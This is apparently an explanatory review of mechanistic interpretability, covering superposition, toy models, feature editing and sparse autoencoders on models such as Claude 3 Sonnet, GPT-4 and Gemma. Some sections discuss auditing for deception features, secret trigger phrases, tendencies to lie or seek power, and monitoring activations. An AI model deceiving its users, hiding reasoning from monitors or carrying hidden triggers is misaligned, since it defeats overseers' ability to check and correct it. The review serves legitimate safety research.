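# Mechanistic interpretability as a route to transparent and steerable language models: prospects and limits

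## What are features, and what is superposition?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network by finding the parts it computes with and working out how they fit together. Most current work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model, called weights, until the model predicts text well, so nobody designs or documents the rules it follows. One influential explanation for why these models are so hard to interpret is that they represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts' representations have to overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

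### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all language models are transformers, a design in which the text passes through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

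For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is thousands of entries long in a large model. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Most layers also contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block with a hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, the neuron's activation. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

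A list of n numbers can also represent an arrow in n-dimensional space, which is why most of the field's vocabulary is geometric. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, distinguishes the residual stream from neurons. Someone could rotate all the axes of the residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to represent a concept. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. This makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons during training, but does not guarantee it.

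### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a sentence mentioning a dog. The term is hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes real regularities that people have not yet grasped, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding network relies on. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with this third definition in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

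The usual assumption about how a model represents features is the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as though gender were a direction in the space. In general form, each feature i has a direction wᵢ, its strength fᵢ is the length along that direction, and features combine by addition:

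h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where h is the list of activations. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of h with the feature's direction (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). A neuron in the next layer does just this with its incoming weights, so a feature stored as a direction is available in one step. That is the main theoretical reason to expect linear representations. The features themselves can still be very complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

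In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several other models. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim that features are directions to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

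An example from Lee and colleagues shows why the choice of feature matters so much. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the board from its activations. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours". Lee and colleagues add that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in a readable form. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

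### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

If every feature had its own neuron, interpreting a network would largely be a matter of labelling neurons. Early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 do contain neurons that detect curves and apparently little else, but Elhage and colleagues report that such specialized neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. For example, a polysemantic neuron might fire on both Korean text and web addresses.

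The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents far more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could use these directions for its features. Each feature would then spread over many neurons, and each neuron would take part in many features.

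When two feature directions overlap, activity in one feature produces a false signal in the readout of the other, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes two conditions in its definition of superposition: the directions overlap, and a single decoding procedure still recovers each feature's value to a stated accuracy. The first condition refers to feature directions, not neurons, because neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons.

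### The toy model

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so nobody can check directly whether they overlap. Elhage and colleagues got round this by inventing the features themselves. Their input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct it:

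h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction in turn, which is the linear readout described above. The bias b adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU removes whatever ends up negative. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

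L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importances stand in for the fact that some features matter more than others for predicting text or recognising images.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger versions (20 features in 5 dimensions, 80 in 20) also stored more features as sparsity rose, with the less important features sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last. A comparison network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, at any sparsity.

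### Five features in two dimensions, by hand

In the pentagon, the features A, B, C, D and E are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features 144 degrees apart. In this example, every bias is −0.31 and active features have the value 1.

| Active features | Readings of A, B, C, D, E before the bias | Output after bias and ReLU |
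|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B (72° apart) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C (144° apart) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, its neighbours B and E falsely read 0.31. The bias cancels this and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, leaving only A. Two neighbours present together are also recovered, since each raises the other's reading. The network fails in the third row, where A and C are present. They nearly cancel, so each reads 0.19, and the bias removes both. B lies between them and gets 0.31 from each. Its reading of 0.62 is large enough to stay positive after the bias, so the network outputs only B, which was absent from the input.

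Unit-length arrows are a simplification, and with them a lone active feature whose true value is 1 is returned as 0.69. The trained pentagons had longer arrows, which offset the bias. With lengths of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the feature would be returned as 1. A and C together would still produce a phantom B.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. At 80% sparsity, two or more of the five are active on 26% of inputs, at 90% on 8%, and at 99% on about one input in a thousand. Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which two on/off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. This fails only when both are on, because h is then zero and both read as absent. If each is on with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared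 with p for keeping one feature and discarding the other. Sharing therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller. Without the ReLU, a linear readout cannot account for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Sharp transitions

The change from one arrangement to the next is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of the features and varying the importance of the second from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The second feature was either not represented, given the dimension to itself, or represented in the opposite direction to the first along the same dimension. Clear boundaries separated these three outcomes. The change is also abrupt in theory, because each arrangement has its own loss curve and the best arrangement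 switches where two curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, meaning a discontinuous change rather than the stricter notion from physics.

With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, each feature got a fraction of a dimension, counting overlaps as shared space. These fractions clustered at particular values: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, and 2/5 for pentagons. They clustered because the features spread out like charges repelling each other on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equal importances and sorts the outcomes by how many features the network effectively represents: no more than there are dimensions (no superposition is needed), more than that but fewer than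 all (partial representation), or all of them (full representation).

### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues set a second task to test whether a network can compute with features in superposition, as well as store and retrieve them. The features could be negative, and the network had to output the absolute value of each. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 100 features and 40 neurons, so this method could handle only 20 features.

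When features were always active, every neuron served one feature. When each feature was active 10% of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a handful of highly polysemantic neurons represented the least important features, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The middle of this range resembles real networks, where single-feature and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer.

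The researchers traced one of the tricks involved. A neuron reads feature P with weight 2 and feature Q with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If P is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for P but an erroneous 4 for Q. If Q is −1, the output for Q is a correct 1, and the error in P's output is only 0.25. Nearly all the interference therefore goes from P to Q. A second neuron strongly lowers Q's output when P would interfere with it, and the final ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero.

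Later work has made the claim about computation more precise and narrower. A network can store far more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues collect results showing that a layer of width m can store a number of on/off features that grows exponentially with m, provided few are active at once. But Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a network of width m, with fixed depth and precision, can compute only on the order of m²/log m "both of these are on" functions if it must be able to compute any selection of them.

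Researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It beat the baseline of computing 50 features perfectly and dropping the rest, which they interpreted as computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared once the mixing was removed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task. With squared error, the network dropped half the features. With a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, it developed a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. Copying one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons switched the output accordingly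 in every pair they tried, which is strong evidence for that code. The loss cannot be the only factor that determines whether features share neurons, since the 2022 experiment found sharing with squared error, on another function and with features of unequal importance.

### From the toy model to language models

The toy experiments show that superposition can happen, and that ordinary training produces it when features are rare and the model has a nonlinearity. Some of the resulting neurons respond to a single feature, and others are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of neuron types to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometry. They studied superposition because overlapping features make it hard to list everything a model represents, and they hoped to base safety claims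 on such a list.

Several of the toy model's assumptions are doubtful for language. Most of the experiments used independent features, but the properties of real text tend to occur together. The 2022 paper found that features which occur together get separate dimensions if there is room and lie side by side if there is not. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) extends this work to a network that compresses records of which words occur in passages of internet text. In that network, overlapping features that tend to appear together reinforced one another, much as A and B do in the pentagon. The feature directions also formed clusters of related meaning and cycles like those in real language models. This evidence suggests that interference is partly useful signal, not only noise to filter out.

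Capacity also depends on how the next layer reads the features, not just on how many almost-perpendicular directions fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two assumptions that people often treat as one: that activations are sums of feature directions, and that the next layer can recover the features' values with a linear readout. The second is far more demanding. Shi and colleagues report that for one linear readout to work on every combination of k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k². Decoding that exploits sparsity needs a width roughly proportional to k, but it is a search procedure, and a single transformer layer has only a weighted sum and a nonlinearity.

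The evidence for superposition in real language models is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that strong superposition should make a model's loss inversely proportional to its width, and the open-weight models they examined came close, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 compared with the predicted 1. However, their analysis treats each token as one feature and covers only the final part of the model, where activations turn into predictions. It leaves out the intermediate layers, where most of the features of interest would be. Polysemantic neurons prompted the superposition hypothesis, but Shi and colleagues find that nobody has yet measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

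## Why would separating the features make a model transparent and controllable?

Suppose a developer wants to be sure that a language model will never deliberately deceive its users. Testing cannot prove this, because testers can try only the prompts they think of. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts are possible. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that machine learning normally deals with average performance over a range of inputs, whereas a claim like "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case.

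A model has far fewer parts than possible inputs. If someone could list every feature the model represents and check what each one does, their conclusions about the model would hold for any prompt. Elhage and colleagues made this argument near the end of their 2022 paper.

### Listing and unfolding

Elhage and colleagues call any method that lets people enumerate all of a model's features a "solution to superposition". They treat enumerating the features as equivalent to "unfolding" the model's activations, which means converting them into the activations of a larger, imaginary network in which each feature has its own neuron. They think a network in superposition behaves like a noisy, compressed version of this larger network.

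One half of the equivalence is simple, because anyone who can unfold the activations can list the features by listing the neurons of the larger network. For the other half, suppose someone has the full list of feature directions and wants to know which features are active. There are more directions than dimensions, so many different sums of features would produce the same activations. But only a few features are active at once, so the right sum probably has few terms. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, provides methods for finding it. In several standard settings, recovering k active features out of n requires on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. For 100 active features out of a million, that expression is about 920, so a residual stream with several thousand entries might be enough, depending on the constant factor.

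Elhage and colleagues claim only that unfolding works "with high probability", and the pentagon from the toy model shows how it can fail. When A and C are both active, their arrows add up to one of length 0.62 that points exactly along B. The sum with the fewest terms that gives this result is B alone, which is wrong. A complete list of directions does not help if too many features are active at once for the number of dimensions.

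Superposition also makes the list hard to compile. If all the directions were at right angles, a researcher could find one feature, subtract its direction from the activations, and search what was left for the next. In the pentagon, subtracting A's direction leaves a single dimension, and then subtracting B's leaves nothing in which to find C, D and E.

More familiar kinds of analysis have the same problem. A weight connecting two neurons is easy to interpret if each neuron represents one thing, but if each takes part in dozens of features, the weight belongs to many connections between features at once. A researcher worried about manipulation might also check whether a new activation points in a similar direction to activations from known examples of manipulation. But Elhage and colleagues warn that unrelated features can have overlapping directions, so high similarity might mean nothing.

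### From a list to a safety claim

Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list of features would support claims of the form "no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z", where a circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. They explain in a footnote that simply checking the list for deception features would be the wrong test, because a model that represents the world will also represent the bad behaviour in it. Without such features, it would struggle to follow a crime novel or recognize a phishing email.

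For example, an auditor might accept a deception feature that helps the model interpret a character's motives, but not one that influences its reports about its own work. This boundary would be difficult to draw because deception features must also affect the output when a model writes a liar's dialogue, and the auditor would need to distinguish this from the model lying to its user. Olah notes that safety researchers may only be worried about "deliberate" failures, and that it is very unclear how to formalize this idea.

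Elhage and colleagues also hoped that a full list of features would reveal "unknown unknowns", problems nobody thought to look for. To train a probe, someone must first choose a property and collect examples of it. Similarly, people write test prompts for problems they already suspect. A complete list would include features nobody suspected, such as one that detects a secret trigger phrase, and an auditor could find them by working through it. The auditor would still have to recognize that such a feature was a problem.

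Olah gives another reason to start from a model's parts. It is easy to find false evidence for a plausible guess about a network, because much of what the network computes is correlated with what the guess describes. For example, an image classifier might detect snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and dog heads in the next. A linear probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog detector" there, although the network has not yet combined those features. Olah wants researchers to be able to check such claims against features and the connections between them, much as mathematicians can in principle check a theorem against axioms.

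A safety claim has to hold for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, so an explanation that covers only some inputs is not enough. In the toy model, features that often occur together tend to get directions at right angles, so a researcher could understand the model's behaviour on a narrow range of inputs without solving superposition. Elhage and colleagues rejected this approach for safety purposes because it would not cover every input.

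### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to solve superposition: train models that do not have it, find the features in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. They thought all three would work if the model's performance did not matter, but that all three looked very difficult for modern language models.

Removing superposition during training is easy in the toy model. The researchers suggest adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. The network then drops its less important features and ends up with a higher loss. They also tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to small changes in its input designed to cause errors. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took changes 80% as large as the input.

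They expected that a language model without superposition would need many more neurons to perform as well, because so many of its features are rare. For example, language models have information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of these people would be inactive almost all the time.

A mixture-of-experts model can have several times as many neurons as a standard model for a similar amount of computing, because its neurons are in blocks and only a small fraction of the blocks run for any given token. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, and thought that competitive models without any might be possible. The sharp transitions in the toy model also encouraged them, because if superposition disappears completely beyond some boundary, developers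 might be able to eliminate it rather than just reduce it.

The second approach leaves the model alone and searches for its feature directions after training. Researchers record the activations of m neurons on d inputs in a table H, and then look for two tables whose product approximates it:

H ≈ AB

Here A is a d × n matrix that records how active each of the n features is on each input, and B is an n × m matrix that contains the feature directions. Most entries of A must be zero, because few features are active at a time. Finding A and B is called sparse coding or dictionary learning. Most later work has used sparse autoencoders for this, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions.

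This approach doesn't harm the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues expected it to be harder in other respects. Nobody knows how many features to look for. The features found don't correspond to physical parts of the network, so relating them to the network takes an extra step. For a large model, H would have millions of columns and billions of rows, and there might need to be a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. Interference pushes a model in the right direction when developers train it to avoid superposition, but this search starts with a finished model, which keeps whatever overlap it has.

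The mixed approach is to train a model with somewhat less superposition and then search for the features that still overlap. Elhage and colleagues argue that reducing superposition slightly should barely increase the loss, because training should settle on the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss, and the loss is almost flat near a minimum. The argument does not establish how far developers could reduce superposition before the loss rose noticeably, or whether the search would be much easier by then.

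### Changing one feature at a time

The case for controlling a model starts from the same picture as the case for understanding one. In ordinary software, a programmer who changes a variable affects only that variable and whatever the code computes from it. If features are a model's variables, people should be able to adjust them in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". His best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of the company's model in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

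"Changing one thing" includes changing what follows from it. Amodei describes how a model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". If someone turned off "Texas" and turned on "California", the answer should become "Sacramento". That is a proper effect of the edit, whereas a change in the language of the answer would be a side effect.

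The linear picture from the toy model gives the size of the side effects. To change feature j from its current strength fⱼ to a new value c, one adds a multiple of its direction to the activations:

h′ = h + (c − fⱼ)wⱼ

The linear reading of any other feature i then changes by

(c − fⱼ)(wᵢ · wⱼ)

The edit doesn't change feature i if the two directions are at right angles. Otherwise, it also changes feature i, by an amount that grows with the size of the edit and the overlap between the directions.

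In the pentagon, an edit meant to turn on one feature can turn on a different one instead. Suppose C is active and someone also sets A to 1. The activations are now the same as if A and C had both been in the input, and the network outputs only B. The edit has failed to turn on A and has erased C.

Five features in two dimensions is an extreme case. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so most side effects of a modest edit would be tiny. But an edit that sets a feature to ten times its usual strength makes them ten times larger, and the model may have millions of other features for it to affect. In trained networks, features with related meanings also often lie closer together than random directions do, so an edit is most likely to disturb the concepts nearest to its target.

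The three ways of dealing with superposition are therefore not equally good for control. A model without superposition would have separate variables. Finding the features afterwards gives people a list of separate features, but they still have to edit the shared activations, where the features' directions overlap.

### What the argument assumes

Both halves of the argument depend on premises that could be false.

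| Premise | What transparency loses if it is false | What control loses if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Features are directions | A list of directions misses some of what the model represents, or splits it into fragments | For some concepts, there is no single number to adjust |
| The list is complete | Nobody can conclude that the model lacks a harmful feature or circuit | People can still edit the features they know, but cannot confirm that nothing else changed |
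| Descriptions match what features do | A correct analysis of the features can support false conclusions about behaviour | An edit changes something other than what its label suggests |
| People can read the connections between features | Auditors can find that a model represents deception, but not what it uses the feature for | People have to discover the effects of each edit by trial and error |
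| One feature can change without moving others | Experiments that test a description by changing the feature become hard to interpret | An edit changes several things at once |

The first premise already has exceptions. For example, some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and increasing the activations along a "Tuesday" direction could move them off it. The argument can still hold if such cases are few and researchers can list them separately, but a guarantee about every feature would have to cover them too.

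A partial list of a model's features can reveal a problem if it includes a harmful feature, but only a complete list can show that the model has no harmful features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the list covered at most about 3% of them. That is enough to find interesting features to study or edit, but far too little to rule out harmful ones by enumeration.

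The toy model shows how a description of a neuron can mislead. In the absolute-value experiment, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with smaller weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would conclude that it represented only the main feature, even though its weaker activations were much more mixed. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found the same pattern in language models. A feature from a learned dictionary could mislead people in the same way if its label is based on its strongest examples.

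Researchers also disagree about whether they need to solve superposition first. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. If he is right, transparency would not require separating features, but it would still require correct descriptions and readable connections.

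### A billion features to read

Even a complete and accurate list of features would be too long for people to read. An auditor working eight hours every day, at ten seconds per feature, would need about 950 years to review a billion features. Olah therefore wrote in 2023 that the plan requires solving scalability as well as superposition.

Olah's preferred answer is that features are themselves organized. Image classifiers contain families of features that differ in only one variable, such as the angle of a curve. Language models appear to contain neurons for "token X in language Y", with many values of X and Y. Someone who understands the pattern does not need to study every member, just as they can understand a large database without reading every entry. Olah expects superposition to hide this organization, because related features would interfere more if they were stored close together.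 Related features clustered together in later experiments, which suggests that some of this organization survives.

The other answer is to have AI systems interpret the features. Amodei says Anthropic already uses AI to describe features in human terms. Olah thought this approach had a significant chance of proving very important, but he worried about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI. There may be ways to deal with an untrustworthy auditor, but he suspected that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, making it less useful as an independent check.

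### Later statements of the hope

Olah called the idea of using a complete set of features to make claims about all of a model's behaviour "vague" and "highly speculative". He described it as a north star for Anthropic's research and said there was a significant chance it would not work.

Two years later, Amodei was more confident, and said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he wanted a "brain scan" that would be likely to find a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he feared that AI might advance so quickly that this would be too late.

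Amodei's target is less demanding than the one in the 2022 argument. A tool can detect most problems without a complete list of features and without proving that any behaviour is impossible. His plan also treats problems mainly with the usual methods of training and aligning models, rather than by editing features. He compares those methods to a drug, and the scan to an MRI that a doctor uses before and after prescribing it.

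Two of the leading research groups have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations. That reason would apply whether or not a complete list of features is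 possible, so the shift is only weak evidence against the 2022 argument.

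## How far have sparse autoencoders separated the features?

Before they settled on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's researchers tried to build language models without superposition. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains why with a small example. Suppose a single on/off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better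 predictions. The researchers concluded that architectural changes would not produce a language model with one meaning per neuron, and instead looked for the features of ordinary models after training.

### From activations to a sparse code and back

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on activations recorded from a language model. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activations h and computes one number for every feature in the dictionary:

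fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a bias. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the features as a set of linear probes without labels. The dictionary has many more features than h has entries, but most of the fᵢ are zero for any given token, so they form a sparse code. The second layer, the decoder, turns this code back into activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

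ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Each direction dᵢ has length 1, and c is a constant. Researchers usually take the decoder's directions as the features, because the encoder's weights may reflect more than the feature they detect.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, discourages activity, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser code. No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. People or AI systems label them afterwards, mostly by reading the texts that activate them.

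The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true strength is 1 and nothing else is active, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets a feature's value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature, and its penalty depends on how many features are active, not how strongly.

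An autoencoder can reach a low loss and still identify the wrong features. When A and C are both active in the toy model's pentagon, an autoencoder with all five correct directions could reconstruct the activations perfectly either as A plus C, with an L1 penalty of 2, or as a weak B, with a penalty of 0.62. Training favours the second reconstruction because its penalty is lower, even though it is wrong.

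Some methods for finding sparse codes are stronger than autoencoders, including some that search for the best combination of features separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model could not access. An encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers, so the next layer could probably extract any feature that the encoder can.

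*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines two relatives of the autoencoder that appear in recent work. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features describe a step of the computation. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, so a feature spread over those layers can appear as a single entry.

### From 512 neurons to commercial models

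Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features in detail. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron matched this feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A human annotator who scored random samples could usually describe what a feature responded to, but could not even guess what the typical neuron responded to.

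Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Many features were abstract. One responded to a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and other errors in code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

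About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they did not activate once in 10 million tokens. That left roughly 12 million in use. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features presumably includes the dead ones.

OpenAI published its own dictionary for GPT-4 a month later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. They reduced the share of dead features to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic obtained from a dictionary twice the size.

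### Open dictionaries

Outside researchers cannot examine the activations of Claude or GPT-4, so they depend on dictionaries for models with public weights. The most extensive collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer, as well as transcoders for every layer. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and the largest have a million. The collection also has crosscoders that cover four layers of each model. For the chat versions of the models, the researchers fine-tuned the base-model dictionaries on the chat models' own replies.

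With Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind emphasized coverage of layers over the size of any one dictionary, and the largest dictionary is far smaller than the ones from 2024. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like autoencoders, but it hopes others will find the collection useful.

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model did something concerning and look for important features that were active in it. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them for syntax or particular words. In one experiment they therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. They compared this autoencoder with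 an ordinary one, both trained on activations from the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on a turn in which the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn, but they were less precise. When the judge had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. An investigator who starts from a known problem doesn't need a complete dictionary, only some features that help explain the problem.

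### What the reconstructions leave out

One way to test a dictionary is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bricken and colleagues compared this increase in loss with the increase from setting the MLP's activations to zero. Their dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides, and their dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

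On the same kind of measure, the GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues consider that number misleading. The score is relative to setting the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Using a different measure, they found that GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicts only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By that standard, the 16 million features leave out much of what GPT-4 had learned.

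The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the part autoencoders miss is far from random, so it cannot be dismissed as noise. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did, whereas one might expect the difficult contexts to change if a bigger dictionary simply filled in missing features.

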